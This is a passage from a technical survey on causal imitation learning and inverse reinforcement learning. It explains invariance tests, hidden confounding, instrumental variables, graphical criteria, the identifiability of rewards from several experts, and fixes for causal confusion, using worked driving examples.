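Another source of false alarms in demonstrations is that consecutive frames resemble each other, while the standard test treats rows as independent. Suppose closing speed and the driver's noise each have a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next. The variance of the estimated slope is then about 9.5 times what the usual formula gives. A nominal 5% test comparing the slopes of two drivers with identical rules would produce a false positive about half the time. Treating each demonstration as a single unit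 avoids the problem but may leave only ten units.

Even when some set passes, the experts may follow different rules, as in the earlier case of the harder-braking driver on quieter roads. The true causes can also pass when the rules differ, if the test is too weak to detect the difference. For example, if two drivers have slopes of 1 and 1.1, all variances are 1, and the data contain 100 independent moments from each driver, a 5% test of equal slopes detects the difference about 11% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 1,570 moments per driver.

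A range for the difference is more informative than a yes-or-no answer about whether the drivers differ. With 100 moments from each driver, the 95% interval extends about 0.28 either side of the estimate, so even if the estimated difference is zero, one driver could be braking a quarter harder than the other.

Bühlmann stresses that the test applies only to the observed environments. If ten drivers follow the same rule, that is some evidence that an eleventh does too, but the inference depends on how the drivers were chosen.

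### Hidden causes that differ between environments

A variable that the expert saw but the log omits can make the rule appear to vary. Karlsson and Krijthe, in *Detecting Hidden Confounding in Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (2023), test for such variables by comparing environments. They assume that a system's mechanisms change independently from one environment to another. How hard drivers brake at a given closing speed should then be unrelated, across environments, to how much closing speed varies on their roads. If the two are correlated, a hidden common cause may be responsible.

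A driving example shows the trace. Suppose brake lights two cars ahead, u, affect both the closing speed and the driver:

x = u + ν

a = x + u + ε

The log records only x and a. When Var ν = 1, regressing a on x gives a slope of 1 + Var u / (Var u + 1).

| Var u on this road | Var x in the log | Apparent slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.90 |

All the drivers follow the same rule, but the apparent slope rises with the variance of x. Without u, nothing would cause this pattern.

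The evidence is indirect. Cautious people who brake hard may also avoid busy roads, which would link the two quantities without any hidden variable. If u has the same variance on every road, the slope is wrong by the same amount everywhere, so there is no pattern to find. The approach also needs many environments, because each contributes only one slope and one variance, and two points always lie on a line. A dataset with two hospitals therefore can't support such a test, though one with forty drivers might.

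In *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025), Karlsson and Krijthe develop a two-stage test that first estimates the mechanisms in each environment and then checks whether they depend on each other. The test allows the environment to directly affect the outcome, so it can be used to look for hidden variables in expert data even when experts follow different rules.

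### Testing an earlier state as an instrument

Shao and colleagues dealt with hidden noise by using the recorded past as an instrument, but conceded that one generally cannot verify how far back to go. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, offer a test for how far back to go. In their model, a hidden influence such as a driver's distraction affects the actions at several consecutive steps. Recent states are then invalid instruments because the distraction helped produce them, while a state from before it began is valid.

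For each candidate past state, the test works as follows:

1. Find a function l of the current state such that the remainder, action minus l(current state), averages zero whatever the value of the past state.
2. Test whether the remainder is fully independent of the past state. Its spread and shape, as well as its average, must not depend on that state.
3. If it is not independent, discard the candidate and try an earlier state.

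If the model is correct, a valid instrument always passes the test with unlimited data, so a clear failure rules a candidate out. Whether a pass is evidence of validity depends on the noise distribution. Zeng and colleagues prove that in a linear model where all noise is Gaussian, every candidate passes, valid or not.

Suppose the true rule is a = s + n, where s is the current state and n is the hidden noise. Let a past state have a covariance of 1 with s and 0.5 with n. Its covariance with n makes it invalid. Step 1 then chooses l = 1.5s, because the remainder a − 1.5s has zero covariance with the past state. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance implies independence, so step 2 finds no dependence. The test passes, and the learner adopts a response that is 50% too strong.

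With non-Gaussian noise, some feature of the remainder other than its average usually still depends on an invalid past state. Zeng and colleagues show that in linear models it is enough for either the noise in the states or one hidden influence on them to be non-Gaussian. For nonlinear models, they need a more technical condition on the joint density of the remainder and the past state, which an analyst can't readily confirm.

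Their search procedure is also less reliable on small datasets. It starts with the most recent state and accepts the first one that the test fails to reject. With few demonstrations, the test rejects little, so the procedure tends to stop at a state that is too recent, which defeats the purpose of the method. A safer approach would be to check whether the learned policy stays about the same when older states serve as instruments, although older states predict the present less well and make the estimates noisier.

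### Why no test works for every kind of data

More data would fix low power if the analyst knew what kinds of rules to consider, but without any such restriction it does not help. Shah and Peters proved this in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2020). A conditional independence test checks whether two variables are unrelated once a third is known. Testing for invariance is an example, because invariance means that the action is unrelated to the driver's identity once the causes are known. Shah and Peters showed that, for continuous variables, a test that raises false alarms at most 5% of the time under every possible distribution also detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

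In a two-driver version of the argument, both drivers meet the same traffic, but one follows a = x + ε and the other follows a = 1.5x + ε. Each row is equally likely to come from either driver.

1. Divide the range of closing speeds into cells so narrow that no two recorded values are likely to share one.
2. Toss a coin for each cell to assign it to one of the drivers. Now imagine a world in which each driver only ever meets closing speeds from her own cells.
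3. In that world, the closing speed reveals who is driving. A single rule therefore covers both drivers: multiply x by 1 in some cells and by 1.5 in the others. The rule is absurdly jagged, but it is invariant, so a valid test may reject it at most 5% of the time.
4. Average over all the ways the coins could fall. Each recorded closing speed then comes with a driver chosen by a coin toss, just as in data from the two real drivers.
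5. The test can't tell these situations apart, so it also rejects the real drivers' data only about 5% of the time, although their rules differ.

A larger dataset does not solve this problem, because the cells can be made narrower for any finite amount of data. The solution is to exclude jagged rules in advance. ICP's usual tests do so by assuming that the relation is linear, and other tests assume that it is smooth enough to estimate well. The problem also disappears when the conditioning variables take only a few values, such as the colour of a traffic light, because each value then recurs often enough to compare the drivers directly. A pass therefore always means that the relation is invariant if the rule belongs to the class that the test considers. Smoothness is a mild assumption for low-dimensional measurements such as closing speed, but the result depends on it much more for camera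 images, since almost no image recurs.

The search for invariant subsets can also require too much computation. With 60 variables, ICP may have to test about 10¹⁸ subsets, which would take more than 36,000 years at a million per second. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025), Gu and colleagues show that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant solution exists across two environments is NP-hard, even for linear relations. A fast method for all cases would therefore also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

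The result concerns the worst case. Many real datasets may be easier, and Gu and colleagues give an efficient method that works under additional conditions. If gradient-based training finds no invariant predictor, the experts may follow different rules, but because of this result, it is also possible that the search missed a predictor that exists. Only an exhaustive search, like the full version of ICP, supports the claim that no set passes.

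### When nobody recorded the environments

Many expert datasets have no environment labels, and the learner's own stored attempts cannot replace them. An analyst might try to infer the groups from the data. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2021), Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel first train a reference model by ordinary training. They then search for the division of the data on which this model most violates the IRM condition, and train an invariant model on that division. This works well on digits whose colour predicts the label better than their shape does, because the reference model relies on colour and the division reveals that colour is unstable. If the reference model relied on shape, the same procedure would make shape look unstable. The analyst therefore needs to know which feature ordinary training will prefer.

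*A Step Towards the Applicability of Algorithms Based on Invariant Causal Learning* (Guerrero Santillan, 2023) uses decision trees to create environments for ICP. For each variable, a tree finds the thresholds that best separate different values of the target, and each range between thresholds becomes an environment. The procedure keeps a variable as a cause if ICP selects it in the environments made from that variable. On three simulated datasets, it found all the true causes, with at most 4% false discoveries. On two harder datasets, a revised version also found all the true causes, but 8% and 21% of its discoveries were false.

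Splitting the data on a consequence of the action can produce false discoveries. As noted earlier, dividing the braking data by the gauge reading z makes ICP reject closing speed. Any set containing z still passes, because z determines each row's group, so the group adds no information. ICP therefore returns z, wrongly naming the gauge as a cause of braking. Guerrero Santillan acknowledges that the method can't find the direction of a causal relation. Direction is the main thing one needs to know with demonstrations, because the danger is often that a consequence of the expert's actions will be mistaken for a cause.

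No grouping method can solve this in general. Lin and colleagues proved in *ZIN* (2022) that learning the invariant features is impossible without environment labels or other additional information. An example with two cues for braking shows why. Suppose drivers brake half the time, and their recordings come in equal numbers from two cars, but nobody noted which recording came from which car. The first cue agrees with the driver's action 75% of the time in both cars, while the second agrees 60% of the time in one car and 90% in the other. Within each car, the cues are independent given the action.

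In the combined data, each cue agrees with the action 75% of the time, and the cues are still independent given the action. The combined data would have the same distribution if the first cue were the unstable one. Any method that picks the stable cue in one case must therefore pick the unstable cue in the other. A record of which car each row came from would show which cue is stable.

Lin and colleagues show that other recorded information can replace the labels if it satisfies two conditions. First, it must not help predict the target once the invariant features are known. Second, each spurious feature's relation to the target must change with it. The date of each recording could satisfy both conditions if the fleet changed cars in June and the drivers' habits stayed the same. But checking the first condition requires knowing the invariant features, which the analyst is trying to find,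 so someone has to justify it using knowledge of how the recordings were made. A date, a location or a vehicle number is easy to store at the time of recording.

### Stating the causal graph instead

Elias Bareinboim's research group at Columbia University uses a causal diagram of the task instead of comparing environments. The analyst draws the diagram, including the variables that the expert saw but the log lacks, and then applies a graphical rule to check whether imitation can succeed.

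*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the problem can't be detected from the recordings at all. A drone filming a highway records whether each driver accelerates, X, and the positions and speeds of nearby cars, Z, but not a car horn, U₁, or the wind, U₂. Each variable is 0 or 1, and U₁ and U₂ are independent fair coin flips. Z is 1 when exactly one of U₁ and U₂ is 1. The expert hears the horn and sets X = U₁, which always earns the full reward of 1.

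In the log, X and Z look like two independent coin tosses, and the expected reward is 1 for every combination of them. A driver who accelerated at random when the choice didn't affect the reward would produce the same records. An imitator that sees only Z can only guess whether the horn is sounding, so its expected reward is 0.5.

Recordings from a second place would reveal part of this. If U₂ were 1 only 20% of the time there, X would agree with Z in 80% of cases instead of 50%, so ICP would reject the set containing Z. The empty set would still pass because drivers accelerate half the time in both places, so the warning triggered when every set fails would not appear.

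The graphical rule is the sequential π-backdoor criterion, which Kumor and colleagues introduced in 2021. For each action, the analyst chooses the recorded variables that the imitator will use at that step, and proceeds as follows:

1. Redraw the diagram so that all later actions depend only on the variables chosen for them.
2. If the action has no causal path to the reward in this diagram, it can do no harm, and the check moves on.
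3. Otherwise, delete the arrows that leave the action. Any remaining connection between the action and the reward is non-causal.
4. Check whether the chosen variables block every such connection.

If every action passes, an imitator that copies how the expert's action depends on the chosen variables achieves the expert's average reward. In the highway example, no choice of variables works. If the imitator ignores Z, the path from X back to the horn and then through Z to the reward stays open. Using Z blocks that path but opens another, because Z depends on both the horn and the wind. Once Z is known, the horn carries information about the wind, which also affects the reward.

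*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the criterion to a simulated ant robot in a maze. The expert knows which way its body faces, but the imitator has only a compass. A hidden wind disturbs the compass and also affects how hard it is to reach the goal. The compass predicts the expert's turns in the recordings, but using it creates a link between the turns and the wind, so the criterion excludes the compass and keeps the position, joint angles and velocities. The full condition for successful imitation still fails because the body's orientation is missing, and the paper treats the resulting policy as an approximation.

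The paper applies the criterion over a sliding window of fixed length, because applying it to a thousand steps at once is infeasible. The window gives the correct variables if influences last only a limited time and the causal structure repeats from step to step. The paper's two new algorithms reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored the diagram almost always failed. Choosing the right variables was not enough on its own, because small errors accumulated over longer routes. Behaviour cloning with the same adjustment reached 88.9% of the expert's success in a medium maze, 71.2% in a large one and 30.8% with a humanoid robot.

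These experiments show that a correct diagram can be very valuable, but the researchers knew theirs was correct because they designed the hidden influences themselves. For human drivers, someone would have to justify every missing arrow. Data can refute some diagrams, because a missing arrow often implies that two variables are independent given others, and an analyst can test for that independence within the limits Shah and Peters describe. But many diagrams imply the same independences, and an analyst can't tell from the recordings which of them is correct. The guarantee also holds only if the world still works as it did during recording, so it doesn't cover the car with the disconnected gauge.

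A domain expert can at least dispute the diagram's assumptions more easily than those of an invariance penalty. A driving instructor can say whether drivers react to brake lights two cars ahead, but few people could judge whether a set of environments is in linear general position. Where environment labels exist, it seems sensible to use both methods by drawing the diagram, deriving which relations should be the same across experts, and testing those relations.

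The table lists what each check can settle.

| Check | What the analyst computes | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank check (Yin and colleagues) | average products of known exogenous variables with all variables, stacked by environment | little, since the data may still suffice | whether the variable is exogenous and the rule unchanged |
| Search for competing invariant rules (Yin and colleagues) | regressions on every set that includes the exogenous variables | the data allow several invariant rules | whether the rule is unchanged |
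| Count of shifted noise terms, linear Gaussian case | rank of the difference between inverse covariance matrices | some noise terms did not shift | whether coefficients changed instead |
| ICP on every set | a test of invariance for each set | some assumption is wrong, or the rows are dependent | low power, a spurious set that passes, new experts |
| Hidden confounding (Karlsson and Krijthe) | whether the apparent rule varies with the distribution of states | a hidden cause, or mechanisms that change together | hidden causes that are the same everywhere |
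| Instrument test (Zeng and colleagues) | whether the remainder is independent of a past state | that past state is not a valid instrument | everything, if the model is linear and Gaussian |
| Graphical criterion (Kumor and colleagues) | paths in a diagram that the analyst supplies | the chosen variables do not guarantee successful imitation | whether the diagram is correct |

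## When do several experts in known environments determine the reward?

Recorded data alone can rarely show that the experts' circumstances differ enough. In inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst can check this without any demonstrations if they know how each expert's environment works and can assume that all the experts have the same reward. The analyst can then calculate from the environments whether the experts' behaviour would determine that reward.

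### What one expert leaves open

The theory assumes an entropy-regularised expert, who prefers better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. She maximises her total reward plus a bonus for spreading her choices evenly, and a number τ, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. With τ = 1, she takes action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp( r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s) ).

V(s) is the best total she can expect from state s onwards, bonus included. E averages over the next state s′, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. Solving for the reward gives

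r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

At other temperatures, τ multiplies the logarithm, so an analyst who doesn't know τ can recover the reward only up to scale.

Demonstrations reveal π but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any function V, the formula gives a reward for which the observed behaviour is optimal. With 100 states and 4 actions, for example, the reward consists of 400 numbers, but the policy supplies only 300 because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The 100 missing numbers are the values of V. Economists studying similar choice models knew of this problem earlier, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 as well as to Cao and colleagues.

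Replacing one V with another adds h(s) − γE[h(s′)] to the reward, where h is some function of the state. This change is called potential shaping, and h is the potential. Over a whole drive, the −γh(s′) from each step cancels the h(s) from the next, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which no action can change.

How much remains unknown about the reward also depends on the kind of data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what each kind leaves unknown, given unlimited data from a single environment. The table gives their main results for states that the expert can reach.

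| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| choices of a perfectly optimal expert | any change that keeps the same actions best |
| choices of an entropy-regularised expert | potential shaping |
| noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states |
| noisy comparisons of fragments, down to single steps | nothing |
| noise-free comparisons of fragments | the scale, and sometimes everything but the order |

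Noise helps because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so their error rate shows how large the difference is. This works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form.

Potential shaping is harmless if the machine will work in the expert's own environment. It matters when the dynamics change, because the learned reward still averages over s′ using the old dynamics, so the shaping terms no longer cancel.

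### Adding a second expert

Suppose a second expert has the same reward but different dynamics or a different discount factor. The formula must then give the same reward for both experts. Setting the two versions equal gives one equation for each state and action:

[V₁(s) − γ₁E₁V₁(s′)] − [V₂(s) − γ₂E₂V₂(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s).

The right-hand side comes from the demonstrations. The unknowns are the values of V₁ and V₂, two for each state. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward does not change behaviour in this model.

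In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove that the two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients on the left has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition in terms of functions, which is harder to check. The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so the analyst can compute its rank without observing either expert.

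The numbers in this two-state example come from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*; the driving story is added. A driver is either in a queue or on a free road, and at each junction she either stays on her road or turns off. Each stretch of free road is worth 1 to her and each stretch of queue 0, with γ = 0.9. Whatever she does, the next stretch is a queue 75% of the time in a busy city and 25% of the time in a quiet one. Drivers in both cities therefore choose at random, whether they like free roads, hate them or don't care. The matrix has rank 2, but the condition requires rank 3.

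Now suppose that in the quiet city, staying in a queue leads to more queue 75% of the time, while turning off still leads to a queue only 25% of the time. The rank is now 3, and we can solve for the reward:

1. In the busy city, the driver takes both actions equally often, and neither affects what comes next. Both actions must therefore have the same reward within each state, so only the difference between free road and queue is unknown.
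2. In the quiet city, the driver turns off in 63.6% of queues. The log of the odds is 0.558, which must equal 0.9 × 0.5 × (V(free) − V(queue)), so the values differ by 1.24.
3. The reward formula then gives a difference of 1.24 + log(0.5/0.636) = 1, which is the true one.

Two drivers in this version of the quiet city would also be enough if they had different, known discount factors. A single driver there is enough if the analyst knows that the reward depends only on the state. Rolland and colleagues point out that both cases have the same condition, that the actions differ enough in where they lead.

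Environments chosen without special structure usually seem to pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states each, and every pair had the required rank of 35. In a grid of 100 cells, two experts passed when their moves missed the intended cell at different rates.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts is enough to determine the reward if the state includes an exogenous variable, here meaning one that the expert's actions don't affect. For a driver, the weather is such a variable. A bonus for sunny days, however large, would not change any driver's behaviour, because no driver can make a day sunny. This is true even if each expert drives in a different climate.

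Such a gap may not matter if the machine can't control the weather either. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition, under which all rewards that fit the experts lead to the same behaviour in a particular new environment. They tested it on a model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity fluctuates regardless of what it does. The matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799, but the weaker condition held when the new environment was a firm with much larger productivity fluctuations. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, two experts determined the weights exactly.

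### Why passing the rank test is not enough

The rank condition assumes that the analyst knows each expert's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, two environments can satisfy it and still be nearly useless. Suppose that in the quiet city, staying in a queue raises the chance of more queue only from 25% to 26%. The rank is again 3, but the driver now turns off in 50.2% of queues, and a driver who disliked free roads as much as she likes them would turn off in 49.8%. The last column shows roughly how many decisions in queues an analyst would need to tell these two drivers apart 95% of the time.

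| Chance of more queue after staying | Rank | Turns off, likes free roads | Turns off, dislikes them | Angle | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0° | no number is enough |
| 26% | 3 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 0.4° | 130,000 |
| 75% | 3 | 64% | 35% | 22° | 30 |

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show what can go wrong in the 26% case. The reward with the opposite sign, −1 for free road, fits the busy city perfectly and the quiet city almost perfectly. They then move to a third environment, which in the driving story is a city with a bypass. Turning off from a queue there leads to a permanently free road. The real driver would turn off 79% of the time, but a car trained on the opposite reward would do so only 4% of the time. It loses about 4.81 out of a best possible total of 16.2. (The formula they print for this environment puts the choice in the other state, but their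 figure of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

An angle can replace the yes-or-no rank test. The changes to the reward that leave behaviour in an environment unaffected are the potential shaping for its dynamics, and they form a subspace. In the two-state example, this subspace is a single direction once we ignore constants. If the directions for two cities are nearly parallel, a large change to the reward along one of them hardly alters behaviour in either city. With more states, there are several angles between the subspaces, called principal angles. The smallest is always zero because adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect behaviour in any environment. The second smallest, θ₂, is zero exactly when the rank test fails.

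Suppose each expert's behaviour falls short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that in any new environment with the same states and actions, a machine trained on that reward loses at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ depend on the problem and on how randomly the experts act. Going from 22° to 0.4° makes this bound about 3,700 times weaker.

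The angle is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for guaranteeing a particular result. In the 75% case, with rewards between −1 and 1, their formula for the constants allows a loss more than 10¹⁸ times ε̂. They acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that these constants describe the worst case. Their experiment does support using the angle to compare pairs. Two simulated experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the learned reward then worked better in a south wind and in a grid with rearranged controls.

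A reward learned from one expert can also transfer, but only to environments with dynamics close to that expert's. Villin and colleagues divide the loss in a new environment into two parts. One part shrinks as the analyst collects more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but not in any of the available ones, so more demonstrations from the available environments can't reduce it.

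### What the certificate presupposes

The analyst needs to know the dynamics, which is easy in a simulator but harder on real roads. Rolland and colleagues give a formula for how accurate the estimated dynamics must be for a pass to count. Each estimated transition matrix can be off by about 0.05 in the 75% case, but by only about 0.0008 in the 26% case (in spectral norm, a standard measure of a matrix's size). Estimating transition probabilities also requires records of every action in every state, and a good driver's log contains few records of bad actions. The expert must know the dynamics too. If a driver has just moved to a new city and still drives as she did in the old one, her driving isn't optimal under the new dynamics, so the analyst's equations, which assume it is, don't hold.

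The rank condition also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. In the earlier example of a car stopping before a line, making the label depend on the next state kept the rule the same on wet and dry roads. But Skalse and colleagues show that when the reward depends on the next state, behaviour in one environment reveals only the average reward over next states. If full braking stops the car before the line 50% of the time, a reward of 1 for stopping and 0 for overshooting averages 0.5, and so does the reverse. On a road where braking works 90% of the time, the two rewards average 0.9 and 0.1.

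The model of how experts choose must also be correct. If the driver's temperature is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, the analyst will infer that free road is worth half its true value. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations rarely fit such models perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues, extend their guarantees to experts who are not quite optimal, with an extra error that depends on how far the experts are from optimal.

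The hardest assumption to meet with real demonstrations is that all the experts share one reward. Ovinnikov and colleagues count differing preferences as a useful source of variation, but here such differences invalidate the guarantee. They can sometimes be detected, since Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for the possibility that no reward fits both experts. With many actions there are more equations than unknowns, so if the experts' rewards differ, the equations will often have no solution. With only two actions, almost no equations are left over for this check.

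The two cities show how a difference between the drivers' rewards can go unnoticed. Suppose the driver in the busy city doesn't care about free roads but gets a reward of 1 for turning off from a queue. The driver in the quiet city likes free roads as before, and staying in a queue there leads to more queue 75% of the time. The rank is 3, and a single reward, unique up to a constant, fits both drivers perfectly. It gives 0 for staying in a queue, 1 for turning off and −0.22 for free road, although neither driver dislikes free roads. In the city with the bypass, this reward predicts that a driver would turn off from a queue 45% of the time, less often than either driver actually would (54% and 79%).

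Determining the reward also trades off against detecting disagreement between experts. Two experts can have different rewards without contradicting the assumption of a shared reward if the difference is a sum of shaping from one environment and shaping from the other. The less the two kinds of shaping overlap, the more precisely the experts determine a shared reward, but the more differences can go undetected. Extra experts in environments similar to those already covered would add little information about the reward, but would let the analyst check that it is shared.

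Villin and colleagues relax some of these assumptions in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which develops a method for several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. They still assume that the demonstrators share a single reward, which is a weighted sum of known features, so the method doesn't cover demonstrators with different goals.

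## What can be learned by intervening, or by asking the expert?

If researchers can't tell which features an expert used from the recordings or from knowledge of the environments, they can deliberately change a feature and observe the effect. They can make the change in the imitator's inputs, the expert's starting state or the training scenes. Experts can also reveal what they were attending to, through their eye movements or in words.

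### Running the imitator or querying the expert

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first is given images of the windscreen and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the second is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions well, but the first does not drive well because it has learned to brake when the brake light is on. The second drives well despite having less information.

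A simple example shows why the extra information hurts. Suppose a driver alternates between 20 frames of braking and 20 frames of not braking, and the light shows the action from the previous frame. The rule "do whatever the light shows" is then correct in 95% of frames. But on the road, the light shows the imitator's own last action, so an imitator that follows this rule and starts without braking never brakes.

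De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the observations in five tasks: driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a hopping robot (Hopper) and three Atari games. Imitators given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match those without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the imitators given the previous action predicted held-out expert actions better but scored lower when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A network given the car's past positions predicted the recordings better but had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 without the past positions.

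A statistical test on the MountainCar recordings could not identify which variables caused the expert's actions. Once the previous state and action were known, each variable added less than 0.03 bits of information about the expert's next action, whether or not it was a true cause. The previous state and action almost exactly determined the present state, so even the true causes looked redundant.

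De Haan and colleagues therefore search for the causes by testing candidates:

1. Write each candidate causal graph as a string of ones and zeros, one per feature, where 1 means that the feature causes the expert's action.
2. Train a single network on the recordings, drawing a random string for each example. The network receives the string and the features marked 1, with the others set to zero. It can then act as the imitator for any candidate graph.
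3. Choose a string, score the imitator that uses it, and fit one weight per feature to all the scores so far by linear regression.
4. Repeat, choosing features with high weights more often. At the end, keep the features with positive weights.

With 30 features there are more than a billion graphs, but the regression has only 31 numbers to estimate.

The method can score a candidate in two ways. In policy execution, the imitator performs the task once and receives the total reward for that attempt. In expert queries, the candidates act in the environment to collect states. The method then selects the states where the candidates disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and scores each candidate by how well it matches the expert's answers.

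Policy execution found the correct causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. GAIL, the adversarial method, did equally well on Hopper but needed about 1,500 episodes. Policy execution also improved the scores in all three Atari games, where a separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 features. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched an imitator trained on compressed images without the previous action.

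Querying the expert also identified the causes in MountainCar and Hopper, and it took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert to label states the imitator reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to earn similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. But querying the expert did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect proxy for scoring well.

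Neither approach needs several experts or environment labels, so it doesn't matter whether the experts differ in the right way. But both require letting bad imitators act. A car that brakes only when its brake light is on should be tested in a simulator. Policy execution also requires a score for each run, which a dataset of demonstrations doesn't supply. Expert queries don't need a score, but they require an expert who can say what they would do in unfamiliar and possibly dangerous situations.

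Both approaches assume that the features separate causes from everything else. If one feature is the sum of closing speed and the gauge reading, neither approach can remove the gauge without also losing the closing speed. De Haan and colleagues tested this by mixing the MountainCar variables with a random rotation. After 30 episodes of policy execution, the reward was −145 with mixed variables and −137 with separate ones. After 20 expert queries, it was −165 with mixed variables and −140 with separate ones.

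### Choosing where the expert starts

In many tasks it is easier to choose the starting state than to query the expert or score the imitator. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use this to find features that the expert ignored. They record new demonstrations from randomly chosen starting states. For each feature, they then look for a state variable that meets two conditions at the start:

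- it is statistically dependent with the feature
- it is statistically dependent with an expert action in the next few steps.

If no state variable meets both conditions, they mask the feature and train by ordinary behaviour cloning on the rest.

The start matters because later in a drive almost everything is correlated. Past traffic affects the present traffic, the driver's last action and the brake light. At the start, the only common influence is whatever set up the situation, and choosing the state at random removes that influence on the state. If an analyst starts a car at a random speed and distance from an obstacle, the brake light in the opening frame is independent of both, so the method masks it.

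Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the method almost never masks a feature that the expert uses. They assume that the causal structure stays the same over time, that the expert reacts within a known number of steps, and that every feature the expert uses reflects some part of the underlying state. Each of these features therefore depends on a state variable and affects an action, and they must then show that both dependences remain under the random start.

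Other random influences at the start might hide a dependence. For example, a change in speed might raise a feature's value under some conditions and lower it under others, leaving the overall distribution the same. The proof shows that such exact cancellation occurs only for exceptional ranges of those influences, and a small change in the range removes it. Without this cancellation, Hoeffding's statistical test detects the dependence given enough data. A further theorem shows that any feature correctly masked without choosing the starting state is also masked when that state is randomised.

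The method keeps the real causes but may also keep false ones, which is the reverse of ICP's guarantee. Suppose a driver never looks at the speedometer. The method still keeps the speedometer reading, because both the reading and the driver's braking depend on speed. The method removes features with no link to the relevant starting state, but it can't distinguish a feature the expert used from another that reflects the same state.

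The experiments used two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and moving a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). Each image contained a marker showing the expert's previous action. In CartPole, the method masked exactly the feature that encoded the marker, and the imitator performed almost as well as one trained on images with the marker covered by hand. In Reacher, the imitator clearly outperformed ordinary behaviour cloning but did worse than one trained with the marker covered. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute this gap to features that mix the marker with other parts of the image.

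The method needs no reward or expert queries, but it needs new demonstrations, control over the starting state and measurements of that state, so an archive of past driving is not enough. The guarantee also weakens with finite data, because a real but weak dependence can fall below the test's threshold.

### Designing variation into the training scenes

An engineer who builds the training scenes can supply the variation that recordings lack. In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat random changes to a simulator's appearance as interventions. They vary backgrounds, table colours and textures, and they crop and shift the finished images. They argue that the variations don't have to look realistic, as long as they affect the things that will differ in the real world.

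Their first theorem applies the result of Peters and colleagues to the causes of the reward. It assumes a linear Gaussian model and one intervention per variable. Their robots learned from camera images, so the theorem motivates the design but doesn't guarantee that it works.

Their second theorem states that any change that leaves the rewards and dynamics equivalent is "valid", which they define as improving generalisation. That seems too strong, because showing the same scene twice leaves both equivalent but adds no information. The condition is better read as a way to avoid harmful changes than to find useful ones.

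Mozifian and colleagues combine the random scenes with an invariance objective, which trains the network to give two images similar features when the same actions would lead to similar rewards and next states. Two pictures of an arm in the same position should then have the same features, whatever the background. In simulated scenes with new appearances, random variation alone generally wasn't enough, and adding the invariance objective helped in most tasks.

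They then tested the best policy from each method on a real seven-jointed arm that had to touch a target. The arm succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with the invariance objective, 7 of 10 when they also penalised differences in error between scenes, and 5 of 10 with the same kinds of variation but no invariance objective. The direction is encouraging, but if the methods that scored 8 and 5 were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about a third of the time.

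These robots learned from a known reward, which still applied after the background changed. An imitator learns from recorded actions, so anyone who edits a recorded scene has to assume that the expert would have acted the same way in the edited scene. For example, changing the colours of a street image could turn a red traffic light green while the label is still "brake".

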